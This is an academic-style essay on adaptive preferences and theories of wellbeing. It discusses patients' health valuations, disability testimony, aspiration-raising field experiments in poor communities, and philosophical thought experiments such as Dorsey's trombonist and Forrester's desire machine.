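These dialysis patients' ratings have adapted much more than their wants have. A desire theorist can therefore say that illness makes them worse off, because they lack something they want very much. A hedonist has to say that their lives are going nearly as well as healthy people's, apart from any years the illness takes from them. So the patients are a harder case for hedonism than for the desire theory, though critics of adaptive preferences might have expected the reverse.

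A dialysis patient who thinks health would raise her mood to 1.16 may be offering years of her life for a happiness that healthy people don't have. But Loewenstein and Ubel think people care about more than mood, including the range of things they are able to do, and they have some evidence for this. They asked people to think about how their feelings had faded after past events. Afterwards, the participants thought life with paraplegia or an amputation would be better than they had supposed, but they would still give up as much to avoid disability. This suggests that mistaken forecasts of mood don't explain the whole trade-off. But the participants were imagining the conditions, and the exercise might have a different effect on people who have them. To apply a theory of informed wants, we would need to know what dialysis patients would give up if they knew how healthy people feel.

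Asking people who have lived both ways may not settle the matter. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 567 members of the public and 195 people who had been given colostomies, 100 of whom had since had them reversed. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did. Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients had forgotten what it was like and relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them.

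That may be right, but *Happily Hopeless* provides another explanation. The patients whose colostomies were reversed all had reversible ones, and people with reversible colostomies may never have adapted to them. Their low valuations could then be accurate memories of a worse time. Or the current patients may have come to care less about normal bowel function, in which case some of their wants have adapted after all. Researchers would have to question the same patients before and after reversal to separate these explanations.

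### Is it circular to call these preferences adaptive?

Some disabled people rate their lives highly and also say they wouldn't want to be cured. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and her book *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to the way others dismiss what these people say.

Suppose a deaf woman says that her life is good and that she has no wish to hear, and a critic replies that she has merely adapted. People also adapt to being short or growing up in a small town, and nobody discounts their contentment for that reason. So the critic needs to add that deafness is bad for her. But that is what they disagree about, and her testimony is evidence against it, so he is assuming his conclusion in order to dismiss the evidence.

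Someone could avoid the circularity by defining adaptive preferences only by their origin. The deaf woman's preference may well be adaptive in this sense, but that doesn't discredit it, any more than it discredits the injured runner's preference for coaching. Khader's test of whether a preference conflicts with basic flourishing does discredit it, but only if we accept the premise that Barnes disputes. Dale Dorsey argues that talk of adaptive preferences in general is circular in a similar way.

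Barnes defends what she calls the mere-difference view, on which being disabled doesn't by itself make a person worse off. In her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, she answers their objection that this view can't explain why causing disability is wrong. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), she denies that such a view would permit causing disability or withholding treatment for it. Her point about testimony doesn't depend on the mere-difference view. Someone who suspects that deafness is bad can still accept that calling deaf people's preferences "adaptive" isn't enough reason to dismiss their testimony.

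He might find one in independent evidence of loss. If a condition causes pain or shortens life, he can count that as a loss without assuming that disability is bad. The time trade-offs are even better evidence because they come from the patients. A woman who would give up 18 months of life to be rid of her colostomy is herself saying that it makes her life worse, and a critic who believes her isn't begging the question.

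This reply works for colostomies and kidney failure, but not for the deaf woman, who would give up nothing to be able to hear. Researchers also have to separate the effects of an impairment from the effects of how other people respond to it. A wheelchair user might give up a year of life for working legs mainly because her town is full of stairs, in which case ramps would remove much of the loss without a cure. And an impairment can make a life worse in one respect without making it worse overall. A blind man may miss seeing his children's faces and still have as good a life as his sighted brother.

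Barnes is therefore right that critics can't dismiss the testimony on the grounds of adaptation alone, but the testimony could still be wrong. The dialysis patients misjudged how happy they would have been in good health, and a person deaf from birth has even less evidence for comparing her life with a hearing one. But the healthy participants were less accurate than the patients, so the patients' errors are no reason to prefer outsiders' opinions.

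### Asking about exclusion instead

In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon (2020) argues that the term "adaptive preference" conflates two kinds of unreliable preference. She calls preferences "well-being" adaptive preferences if they are a poor guide to a person's interests, and "justice" adaptive preferences if they are a poor guide to just policy. She considers both kinds nonautonomous, but only the first irrational.

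Suppose a woman uses a wheelchair, and her town council meets upstairs in a building with no lift. She used to care about local politics, but lost interest and took up chess, which she enjoys. Her preference for chess may be rational and serve her well, but the council still can't use it as a reason not to install a lift, because she formed it after the stairs had excluded her. An official can see this by asking which options she is shut out of and whether she was entitled to them, without deciding whether her life is going badly or whether disability is bad for anyone.

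This is an attractive way to handle many disputes about access, because disabled people don't have to prove that they are unhappy to get a ramp. Like Enoch's account of the women at the kiln, it explains why people can accept their situation and still have a claim. But it requires a view about which options people are entitled to. Nearly everyone would include attending a council meeting, but it is less clear whether a deaf person is entitled to the option of hearing music, or whether society excludes her from it at all. Begon's distinction also leaves open whether the chess player is as well off as she would have been in politics.

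### Good afterwards, bad beforehand

Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another. This can happen after a transformative experience, one that changes what a person values.

Suppose a painter goes blind at twenty-five and becomes a composer, partly because he can no longer paint as he did. Ten years later, he loves music and finds the thought of painting dull. The invented scores below, out of ten, show how well each career would serve him by the values he holds at different times.

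| Values used to judge | Life as a composer | Life as a painter |
|---|---|---|
| His values at twenty-five, when he could see | 4 | 7 |
| His values after ten years of composing | 8 | 3 |
| The values he would have had after ten more years of painting | 3 | 9 |

At thirty-five, composing is better for him than painting, by 8 to 3. A benefactor who made him give up music and return to painting would harm him. Terlazzo concludes that what a person adaptively prefers can in this way become better for them than the alternatives would now be.

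The comparison is different if we look ahead from the time he was twenty-five. Either path would change his values, so we can't judge both only by the ones he started with. His life would score 8 by the values he would develop if he went blind, and 9 by those he would develop if he kept his sight and painted. The second life would be better, so the adaptive path is still objectionable in prospect. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of wellbeing.

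The second claim is harder to apply than the first. The 8 and the 9 belong to men with different values, and a desire theorist who uses only rankings has no common scale for comparing them. A hedonist can compare how pleasant the two lives would be. The example also stipulates that the painter's life would have been better. If the scores were swapped, going blind would have been the better path, and Barnes could fairly ask how anyone knows which life should get the higher score.

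Still, Terlazzo's distinction explains how blind people's lives can be good even when there is reason to prevent blindness. It is therefore a mistake to argue, as people sometimes do, that if blind people's lives are good, there is no reason to prevent blindness, or that if there is reason to prevent it, blind people must be fooling themselves. The composer can truthfully say that his life is going well and that he wouldn't go back, and a doctor can still have good reason to save another painter's sight.

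### Whose ratings should health services use?

A health service with a limited budget has to compare treatments for different conditions, often by counting quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a worse condition counts as *v*, which researchers can get from time trade-offs. The result depends heavily on whom they ask. In the table, the patients' answer is the median from actual colostomy patients, and the other two groups are invented.

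| Raters | Value of a year with a colostomy | Gain from curing one person for ten years | Gain from saving the life of someone with a colostomy for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, who would give up 18 of 120 months | 0.85 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Members of the public, who would give up 48 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Raters who count only mood and find no difference | 1.00 | 0 | 10.0 |

The service will value a cure much less if it uses the patients' answers rather than the public's, but it will value saving a disabled person's life less if it uses the public's. Disabled people therefore lose something either way. Counting only mood has the oddest result, because it would give no value to a cure that patients would give up more than a year of life to get.

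Loewenstein and Ubel said in 2008 that Britain used the public's answers in deciding whether to pay for new drugs. One reason to consult members of the public is that they pay for the service and might need any of its treatments, but they make the kind of mistake that the healthy people made about dialysis. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* discusses asking people who have recovered. They have had the condition and are no longer adapted to it, but they may misremember it, and there are no cured patients to ask about a permanent disability.

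Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that policymakers can't rely on mood or choice alone and have to combine them in a way that suits the case. That is vague, but the evidence supports more definite advice on some decisions. For pain relief, a health service should listen to people in pain, because outsiders underestimate how bad it is. To value a colostomy reversal, it can tell patients how people feel once they have recovered, then ask what they would give up to have one. When choosing whose life to save, it can count a year of a disabled person's life as equal to a year of anyone else's, whatever value it puts on a cure.

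## Experiments that tried to widen people's aspirations

Vasanti left her violent husband once she had somewhere else to live. Other people might get better options and still want only what they had before. We can't learn from a theory of wellbeing which response is more common. Economists have tried to find out by giving randomly chosen poor people money, a house or examples of success, and later comparing their hopes with those of similar people who got nothing.

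These experiments concern aspirations, which are only some of the things a person wants. An aspiration is a want for one's future that guides one's effort and depends on what one believes is possible. A farmer who would love to own a lorry but would never think of saving for one wants it without aspiring to it. So someone with low aspirations may still want a lot.

### How poverty and low aspirations could sustain each other

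The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, quoted in *The Future in Mind* (Bernard, Dercon and colleagues, 2026), calls the capacity to aspire a "navigational capacity", the ability to read "a map of a journey into the future". Richer people have had more practice at this. They know more people who have changed their lives, and they can recover more easily if they try something and fail. A poor mother may want her daughter to become a doctor as much as a rich one does, but have little idea which school or exam comes first. She lacks experience, but she has not talked herself out of what she wants, as the fox in the fable did with the grapes.

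The economist Debraj Ray calls the people with whom someone compares herself her "aspirations window". Their lives seem close enough to her own that she aims for what they have reached. As Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) explain in *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments*, Ray expects a moderate gap between her position and theirs to encourage effort. If her neighbours live just as she does, she has little reason to try harder. If they are far ahead, catching up would take more than she could ever manage, so she lowers her aim.

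The economists Dalton, Ghosal and Mani (2016) built a model in which poverty and low aspirations keep each other going:

1. A poor person aims low, because her aims depend partly on what she has.
2. Because she aims low, she works and invests less than she could.
3. Because she invests little, she earns little.
4. She is still poor the following year, so she aims low again.

A hypothetical example shows how the loop might break. A farmer harvests ten sacks of grain a year. Fertiliser would cost her two sacks and add five to the harvest, but she buys it only if she is aiming for at least twelve. Each year she aims for what she harvested the year before, so she doesn't buy fertiliser and keeps harvesting ten sacks unless something raises her aim.

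| Invented case | Aim in year one | Buys fertiliser | Harvest minus its cost | Aim in year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | No | 10 | 10 |
| A film raises her aim, and she has two sacks to spare | 12 | Yes | 13 | 13 |
| A film raises her aim, but she has nothing to spare | 12 | No | 10 | 10 |
| Someone gives her two sacks, and she eats them | 10 | No | 10 | 10 |

A film gets the farmer out of the loop permanently if she can afford the fertiliser, even though nobody has given her anything. Otherwise, her higher aim lasts a year. Dalton, Ghosal and Mani suggested that raising people's aims could make them better off without new resources, but Galiani and colleagues point out that people need enough resources to act on those aims. In the bottom row, money alone has no effect, though a real farmer might aim higher as soon as she had two sacks to spare, and spend them on fertiliser.

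### Films in rural Ethiopia

Bernard and colleagues tested whether examples alone could raise people's aims, and gave nobody any money. They worked in Doba, a remote mountain district of Ethiopia where none of the households they surveyed owned a television. In late 2010 they interviewed 1,152 households in 64 villages and invited a random selection of them to watch four fifteen-minute documentaries about people from similar places who had escaped poverty through their own efforts. One of these people, Teyiba, had started a flour-trading business, carrying heavy loads on her back. Another, Beshir, had planned and saved over three years for a water pump. A second group watched a comedy show, in case the excitement of a screening had an effect by itself, and a third group only answered the surveys.

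The interviewers measured aspirations by asking what income and wealth people would like to achieve in their lifetime, and how much schooling they would like their oldest child to have. They measured expectations separately, by asking what people thought they would reach in ten years.

Even before the films, few people in Doba seemed to want only what they had. The men had three years of schooling on average and the women one, but parents wanted fourteen years for their oldest child. The median person aspired to an income of about $4,500 a year, in dollars adjusted for local prices, and the median gap between aspired and actual income was more than half that amount. A 2025 review by Fruttero, Muller and Calvo-González found that open questions about what people would like tend to produce high answers. Still, poverty had lowered these people's aims less than we would expect if the poor were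 content with what they had. The richest third aspired to 1.5 times as much income as the poorest third, but wanted only half a year more schooling for their child.

Five years later, the team found 96% of the households again. People who had seen the documentaries had higher aspirations than the other two groups, by 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The difference in schooling aspirations was about three months, roughly half the original gap between the poorest and richest thirds. Their expectations had risen too.

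They had also changed how they lived. Compared with people who had only answered surveys, each spouse worked nearly half an hour more a day, and households spent 36% more on their children's education. The number of sixteen-to-twenty-year-olds who had finished primary school rose from 7 to 16 per hundred households. Families had about ten fewer days a year when they struggled to get enough food. Their everyday consumption didn't rise, but they owned more household goods and had better houses.

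The documentaries hardly changed reported satisfaction. On a ladder where ten stood for the best possible life, people who had seen them placed themselves about a fifth of a step higher than the survey-only group, who averaged 4.8. They weren't clearly above the people who had watched the comedy, and they reported no more happiness on a second ladder. Bernard and colleagues had reason to check this, because in some models, raising people's hopes leaves them frustrated. A desire theorist who subtracts unmet wants from met ones might have the same worry. These viewers got more but also came to want more, so on that theory their lives could be no better than before.

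It is less clear that the films worked by raising aspirations first. Six months after the screenings, the viewers' savings had nearly doubled relative to the survey-only group's, but the effect on their aspirations was still small and uncertain. Bernard and colleagues suggest that people tried something, saw it succeed and then aimed higher. If so, part of the later rise in aspirations came from having more, as in the second row of the farmer's table. The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The viewers had not become more patient or more willing to take risks, and they hadn't learned new facts about fertiliser. After six months they were slightly more inclined to think that they controlled their own lives, but this had faded by the fifth year, even though they had come to expect more for their own families.

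*Parental aspirations for children's education* (2020), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, reports that mothers, and parents who had never been to school, aspired to less education for their children, especially education beyond secondary school for their daughters. The films raised spending on schooling but didn't change these aspirations or narrow the gap between girls and boys. A mother who thinks that girls don't need college may see a film about a successful flour trader and work harder without reconsidering that belief.

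*Aspiring to more* (Leight, Gilligan and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial elsewhere in Ethiopia, which tested a short video on people who received help from the government's main safety-net programme. The trial included 5,258 adults from 3,220 households, and after nine months the video had no significant effect on aspirations, savings or investment in children's education. Nine months may be too soon to see a change in aspirations, which rose clearly in Doba only by the fifth year. But savings in Doba had risen within six months, so timing can't easily explain the whole difference. Bernard and colleagues chose Doba because it was so remote that people would remember even one film, and they warn that a similar film might do less elsewhere.

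### Women on village councils in India

Some village councils in India reserve seats for women, so girls can watch a woman from their own area govern, whereas they may never meet a successful woman they see in a film. Beaman and colleagues (2012) studied these reserved seats. Galiani and colleagues list their work among studies suggesting that the people the poor compare themselves with can raise their aspirations. Bernard and colleagues cite it among studies in which role models affected schooling or work, especially for the young.

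The reserved seats test the effect of role models less cleanly than the films do. The law that puts a woman on the council also opens the seat to other women, and she may change what the council does for girls. If girls in her village then aim higher, they may be responding to her example or to a real improvement in their prospects. This makes it hard for researchers to isolate the effect of role models. It is less of a problem for anyone who wants girls to aim higher, because a role model helps a girl more when the girl has a real chance of following her example.

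### Cash and a workshop in Kenya

*Aspiring to a Better Future* (Orkin, Garlick and colleagues, 2023) compared encouragement with money among 8,300 people in 415 Kenyan villages over a year and a half. Some attended a workshop on setting higher aims and planning how to reach them, some received cash, some received both, and the rest received neither.

One woman in the workshop's video saves money, takes sewing classes and opens a tailoring business, according to a report by the Mind and Behaviour Research Group (2022) at Oxford. The participants then pictured a future they would like and made plans for it. The charity GiveDirectly provided the cash in a single payment. The group's *Cash transfers and aspirational videos Kenya* puts the payment at $2,237 adjusted for local prices, or about 60% of an average household's annual consumption.

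The workshop alone substantially raised aspirations, investment and living standards. Orkin and colleagues found, however, that the workshop and cash together did about as well as the cash alone. If money were useless to people who aim low, as it was to the farmer who ate her two sacks, adding the workshop should have made a large difference. They suggest that cash may itself raise aspirations, which would leave the people who received it with less need of the workshop.

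Another possible reason is that a village may have room for only so many tailors, for example, so a woman with cash and encouragement can't do much better than one with cash alone. The people who received only cash had also attended a placebo workshop, which described the same economic opportunities without the inspiring stories or planning techniques. So the trial tests what encouragement adds to money and information, but not whether money would have worked without the information.

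Aiming higher after a cash payment also doesn't prove that a person's wants had shrunk and have now recovered. A woman who starts planning a tailoring business when she gets the money may have wanted one all along, just as Jayamma may have wanted a better job at the kiln.

### New houses in Latin American slums

The charity TECHO builds wooden houses for some of the poorest families in Latin America. Each is eighteen square metres, with a raised floor and a sound roof but no bathroom, kitchen or plumbing. A house costs less than $1,000, and the family pays a tenth of that. TECHO couldn't build enough for everyone, so it held lotteries among 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. This let researchers compare winners with losers in the same settlement.

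Before the lottery, only 13% of the households said they aspired to improve their homes, and nearly all of those said money was the obstacle. Fewer than one in five people were satisfied with their walls, and only about a quarter were satisfied with their quality of life. Most of these families had low aspirations for their houses but were still unhappy with them. Some may have hoped to leave the slum instead of improving a house there. Giving up hope hadn't made the rest satisfied, so their answers to a satisfaction survey would not have made them look like people who had what they wanted.

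In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015) measured how the houses affected satisfaction. TECHO had built the houses in two phases, and the final survey took place everywhere at about the same time, so some families had lived in theirs for about 16 months and others for about 24.

| Share satisfied with | Lottery losers | Offered a house, after 16 months | Offered a house, after 24 months |
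|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53% | 73% | 61% |
| Floor | 37% | 57% | 52% |
| Walls | 30% | 59% | 43% |
| Roof | 32% | 61% | 49% |
| Protection from rain | 29% | 54% | 42% |

After 16 months, the share of people satisfied with life was 20 percentage points higher among families offered a house than among those not offered one. After 24 months the gap was only eight points, a 60% drop. The families had at least partly adapted to their new housing, although Galiani and colleagues had expected that poor people might not adapt to something as basic as shelter. The German survey of people who fell into poverty found little such adaptation, so people may get used to better housing more readily than to being poor.

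Interviewers found the houses in nearly as good condition after 24 months as after 16, apart from a slight and uncertain decline in the walls. The families' incomes hadn't fallen during that time. Galiani and colleagues also tested whether the winners' pleasure came from overtaking their neighbours, but richer and poorer winners adapted at the same pace.

The comparison over time is weaker than the comparison between lottery winners and losers. The researchers didn't interview any family at both 16 and 24 months. Instead, they compared one set of settlements with another, and the lottery didn't decide which settlements TECHO reached first. The two sets did look alike beforehand, with 27% of people satisfied with life in each. But satisfaction also rose among the losers, from about a quarter before the lottery to about half afterwards, so something besides new houses was affecting people's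 answers. Two follow-up dates are also too few to show whether the remaining eight points would last.

Even that remainder was large. On a finer measure of satisfaction, it was about as big as the gap between slum dwellers whose monthly incomes differed by $125. The average income was around $55 a person.

### What the neighbours wanted

Galiani and colleagues used the same trial to study the losers' aspirations. A loser who watches a new house go up next door has a nearby example, much like those Ray describes. After 16 months, losers were 56% more likely than winners to say they aspired to improve their homes. After 24 months, the difference had disappeared.

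The difference in aspirations between winners and losers closed because the losers came to aspire to less. The winners' aspirations were at the same level after 24 months as after 16, and their houses were still better. Having less to improve might explain why fewer winners aspired to improve their houses, but it doesn't explain why the difference closed. Galiani and colleagues estimate that the effect shrank by 38% a month. At that rate, about 2% of it would be left after eight months.

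The losers didn't act on their higher aspirations by investing more in their houses, saving more or working longer hours, presumably because they couldn't afford to. Only people in urban slums had raised their aspirations. They had started with better houses than people in rural slums, so the gap between their own houses and the new ones was smaller. This fits Ray's idea that too large a gap discourages people.

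Winners in the later comparison were less satisfied than those in the earlier one, but their aspirations to improve their homes were no higher. This counts against the familiar explanation that satisfaction falls because people who get something soon want something better. The winners may instead have stopped noticing the dry floor, which could matter to a hedonist, or just begun to use the word "satisfied" more strictly. Neither possibility need trouble a desire theorist, since a family that wanted a dry floor still wants one and still has it.

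### How far, how fast, and whether money is enough

The trials suggest that low aspirations can rise. In Doba they rose by between a fifth and a half of the gap between the poorest third and the richest third, which is a modest gain, since the richest third were poor too. Aspirations for daughters didn't catch up with those for sons. Where custom lowers what people hope for, a general improvement in their prospects may not remove that effect.

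The slum families raised their aspirations within 16 months but lost the gain within another eight. In Doba, the viewers' aspirations had barely changed after six months but were clearly higher after five years, by which time their efforts had produced some results. The most likely explanation is that people keep higher aspirations if they can make some progress towards them, but the trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

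The Kenyan results suggest that a large payment alone can raise aspirations about as well as a payment with encouragement, at least over eighteen months and among people who know of some way to use the money. Families who received a better house showed no such rise. They may have aspired to things the survey didn't ask about, and a house is also harder than cash to turn into a business or school fees.

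No trial brought people close to abundance; they went from very little to slightly more. Five years after the films, 69% of the households in Doba still consumed less than $1.90 a person a day. The Kenyan payment would have covered about seven months of ordinary consumption, and TECHO families still had to fetch their water. Most people had to work for whatever else they wanted. Viewers in Doba gave up about fifty minutes of leisure a day to pursue their new aims, which people with plenty would not have to do.

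## The trumpet player and the desire machine

The experiments on aspirations changed people's circumstances as well as their wants. To study how a change in wants alone affects someone, philosophers invent cases and stipulate exactly what changes.

Dale Dorsey describes a man who longs to be a great trumpeter but doesn't have the lips for it. He comes to want a different goal, to be a great trombonist. This new desire is adaptive because he turned to the trombone only when he couldn't succeed at the trumpet. But if he becomes a great trombonist, hardly anyone would say that his success does him less good because he once wanted something else.

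In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines a device that goes much further. It uses minor brain surgery to make its user want everything that happens. She leaves the machine approving of her job, the weather and the day's news, whatever they are. Nothing frustrates her any more, but she has no reason to change anything, and she sinks into lethargy.

The trombonist and the machine's user both have what they want because their wants changed, but the change seems harmless in his case and terrible in hers. A desire theorist has to find a difference between them or accept that the machine is good for its user.

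### Dorsey's two tests

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dorsey argues that adaptation isn't what makes adaptive preferences troubling. Many philosophers assume that these preferences deserve less weight than others, and propose various faults to explain why. Dorsey sets two tests for these proposals. The explanatory test requires the fault to explain why the preference deserves less weight. The red herring test requires the fault to discredit adaptive preferences because they are adaptive. If it would equally discredit a preference that wasn't shaped by limited options, adaptation is a red herring.

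The simplest proposal is that a preference deserves less weight just because it arose when something else was out of reach. This automatically passes the red herring test, since only adaptive preferences have that origin. But it fails the explanatory test, because the trombonist's preference has the same origin and nothing seems wrong with it.

Another proposal is that people who adapt end up wanting objectively worse things. If carrying bricks is a worse job than moulding them, that could explain why Jayamma's acceptance of her job deserves little weight. But people also want worthless things when they have every alternative. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If we discount Jayamma's preference because she wants something worse, we should discount this man's for the same reason, although he hasn't adapted to anything.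 The proposal therefore fails the red herring test. It also gives no reason to discount the trombonist's preference, since playing the trombone is no worse than playing the trumpet.

Elster and Colburn both treat lack of autonomy as the fault, though they look for it in different ways. This account has the same problem. If lack of autonomy discredits preferences, it discredits those that a hypnotist implants as well as those that come from adaptation. A critic could say that adaptation undermines autonomy in a special way, but she would then have to explain why this is worse than the other ways people acquire wants without choosing them. The trombonist's success seems to do him as much good whether he worked for years to change his ambition or simply noticed one day that it had changed.

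The two tests also raise problems for faults that other writers propose. The fable's fox is wrong about the grapes, but people with plenty of options also want things because of false beliefs. A preference may fit badly with a person's other preferences, but indecision can cause that as easily as deprivation. Injustice may have shaped what a woman wants, but it can do so without putting anything out of her reach, as when a racist upbringing makes someone want to avoid her neighbours. A fault broad enough to explain why a preference deserves less weight usually also occurs in preferences that aren't adaptive.

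Dorsey's conclusion is more secure than the red herring test, because it needs only the claim that some adaptive preferences have nothing wrong with them. A critic might object that the test is too strict. Arsenic is dangerous because it is a poison, and the existence of other poisons doesn't make the arsenic in someone's soup a red herring. Adaptation could likewise matter because it is one of several things that destroy autonomy. This objection would work if adaptation always destroyed autonomy, as a sufficient dose of arsenic always poisons, but the trombonist is a good reason to think that it doesn't.

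### Adaptation as evidence

Adaptation might still be evidence of a fault without being the fault itself, just as a fever gives a doctor reason to look for an infection.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 preferences are for things that are bad for the person who holds them. Adaptation produced 60 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900. An observer who knows nothing else about a preference should think there is a 10% chance that it is for something bad for the person. If she learns that the preference is adaptive, she should raise this to 60 out of 240, or 25%. That is enough to justify asking more questions, though three out of four adaptive preferences are harmless.

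The evidence also becomes less useful as the observer learns more. Once she knows that the trombonist loves his instrument, plays it well and understands what he gave up, his history gives her no further reason to worry. An aid worker who meets a hundred women in a week can't learn that much about each of them, so their histories are more useful to her.

These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. A researcher would have to decide which preferences are bad for people before counting how many of those are adaptive. One who assumed that deafness is bad would count deaf people's contentment among the bad preferences, then find that adaptation is a reliable warning sign. Elizabeth Barnes's objection to dismissing disabled people's testimony would also apply to that researcher's figures.

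Adaptation is better evidence about a person's options than about whether something is wrong with their desires. If a labour ministry learns that the women at a kiln gave up hoping for better jobs, it has a reason to find out who closed those jobs to them, even if nothing is wrong with what they now want.

### The experience machine and the desire machine

Forrester designed the desire machine as a counterpart to Nozick's experience machine, which simulates a world to match a person's wants. The desire machine instead changes her wants to match the world as it is. If Dorsey is right, that alone doesn't make the machine terrible.

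| Theory | Experience machine | Desire machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good for her, because it is pleasant | Good for her, because she enjoys everything |
| Desire-satisfaction theory | Bad for her if she wants to do things and not just experience them | Good for her, because she has everything she wants |
| Objective-list theory | Bad for her if she loses real achievements and friendships | Bad for her if her lethargy costs her the same things |

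Desire theorists can object that the would-be novelist in the experience machine never writes her novel. They can't object in the same way to the desire machine, because the person who has been through it isn't deceived about anything and her wants really are satisfied. Forrester thinks she may even be worse off than the novelist, since we pity her for what she has become rather than for her circumstances.

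*The Desire Machine* considers only whether entering would be good for the person who enters, setting aside her effect on anyone else. This restriction matters because people may object to the case on moral grounds. She will come to want every injustice that occurs, and we may dislike that without thinking that it harms her. But even if the machine made her want everything that happens except wrongdoing, she would still have no plans or ambitions of her own, and I suspect most people would still refuse to enter.

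### Judging the change by old wants or new ones

Everyone's wants change over a lifetime, and the machine is an extreme case of this. Forrester assumes that such changes, like changes of belief, can be more or less rational, and considers two standards for judging them.

One way to judge a change in a person's wants is by what she wanted before it. Suppose a woman wants coffee every morning and could rid herself of the want. If she does, she will probably stop making coffee, so by her present wants the change is a mistake. Some desire theorists also hold that a thing benefits a person only while she wants it, so after the change even a free cup of coffee would do her no good. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* discusses the wider problem of people wanting things at one time and getting them at another. Judging by earlier wants counts against almost any change of wants, including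 that of a person who wanted to be an astronaut at five and later stopped.

This standard is less conservative about hopeless wants. The trumpeter has no chance of greatness on the trumpet whether or not he keeps wanting it, so giving up the want doesn't make success any less likely. If he also wants to play in an orchestra, switching to the trombone serves his old wants better. But the same standard implies that a girl who could have become an astronaut and came to love medicine instead made a mistake, and few people would say that she did.

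The other standard is what the person wants after the change. This allows the girl to become a doctor, but it needs some way to choose between possible new wants, since she would favor whichever one she acquired. Forrester suggests that feasibility could decide between them. Someone who could acquire a desire either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking has reason to choose woodworking, because she is much more likely to get what she wants. But if wants that are easier to satisfy are better, the best are those the world already satisfies, which are the only ones the desire machine supplies.

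Zinke reaches a similar result with a "preference adjustment machine". The machine deletes every unsatisfied preference and then creates the strongest possible preference for each existing fact, including whether the number of fish in the Amazon is odd or even. A person might object that she also prefers that nobody tamper with her preferences. Zinke replies that the machine can change that preference first, so she no longer minds when it changes the others.

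Zinke considers the rule that we should satisfy the preferences people already have, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. This gives the intuitive answer about both the trumpeter and the machine. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, a preference doesn't deserve priority just because someone already has it. The natural justifications appeal to a person's autonomy or identity, which are values beyond preference satisfaction.

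### Coherence and its three problems

A desire theorist could instead judge a change by how well it makes a person's wants fit together. On this view, no want is mistaken in itself, but some combinations are. For example, a person shouldn't want something to happen and also want it not to happen, or want what she knows is impossible. She should also want the means to her ends. A change is rational if it brings her closer to having wants that are as free of such tensions as possible. Forrester cites Dorsey's earlier work and Luc Bovens's account of character planning as examples of this approach.

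Coherence accounts well for the trumpeter's case. He knows he can't be a great trumpeter, so he should stop wanting to be one, and playing the trombone fits his love of music. The desire machine, by contrast, replaces most of what its user cares about at once. Her new wants may fit together perfectly, but they don't develop out of her old ones.

Forrester has three objections. The first is that wants have no obvious equivalent of observation. When people make their beliefs more coherent, new observations keep those beliefs tied to the world, but a person adjusting her wants has nothing similar to guide her. Dorsey has proposed using a person's judgement of how good a life is, once she has lived it, as evidence. But someone whose life was shaped by the desire machine would judge it excellent. Each person also lives only one life, so she has only one such judgement to go on.

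Forrester's second objection is that coherence gives the wrong answers about other changes. An adult's desires are too different from those she had at five to count as a more coherent version of them, though nothing has gone wrong. A person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, but it would be better for her to have some. And Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires.

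A defender of coherence might answer that a child becomes an adult through thousands of small changes, each of which made sense at the time, but this answer would also justify a slow desire machine. Suppose the machine altered one want a week, always the one that conflicted most with the user's situation and her other wants. After thirty years she would want everything that happens, though no week's change would have been a large break with what she wanted before.

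The third objection is the most serious for a theory of wellbeing. Coherence may explain why a person shouldn't enter the machine, but it doesn't imply that she would be worse off if she did. Once inside, all her wants are satisfied, so a desire theorist must still count her life as very good. It would be strange to tell her that she ought to stay out for her own sake while admitting that she would be better off inside.

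### Weighting wants by how fitting they are

Forrester's own proposal is that wants, like beliefs and fears, can be fitting or unfitting. Fear of a dog is fitting if the dog could hurt you, and admiration is fitting if its object is admirable. A desire presents its object as good, so it is fitting to the extent that the object is desirable. On this view, a person's wellbeing is the sum

*W* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ,

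where each *f* is the degree to which one of her *satisfied* wants is fitting. A want that isn't satisfied adds nothing.

In the invented cases below, which follow the trumpeter, his fitting wants score 0.8, his barely fitting ones score 0.05, and all his wants are equally strong. If he enters the machine, he becomes so lethargic that he loses most of the good things in his life.

| Invented case | Fitting wants satisfied | Barely fitting wants satisfied | Wants frustrated | Satisfied minus frustrated | Weighted sum |
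|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps longing to play the trumpet | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| He becomes a great trombonist | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| He enters the machine and gains 20 new wants | 1 | 20 | 0 | 21 | 1.8 |
| He enters the machine and gains 100 new wants | 1 | 100 | 0 | 101 | 5.8 |

On a simple count, the machine's user scores far higher than the trombonist, but with weighting, in the third row, the trombonist scores 4.0 and the machine's user 1.8. Weighting does not treat adaptation as a fault, since the trombone is as worthy an object of desire as the trumpet. Forrester's proposal therefore fits well with Dorsey's conclusion.

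The last row is a problem for the proposal. Forrester allows that satisfying an unfitting want may still do a person a little good, and if it does, satisfying enough of them will outweigh satisfying a few fitting ones. The machine makes its user want everything that happens, so she will have an enormous number of satisfied unfitting wants. Many of her new wants will also be quite fitting. If a distant country eliminates malaria, for example, she will want it to, and that is surely a fitting thing to want.

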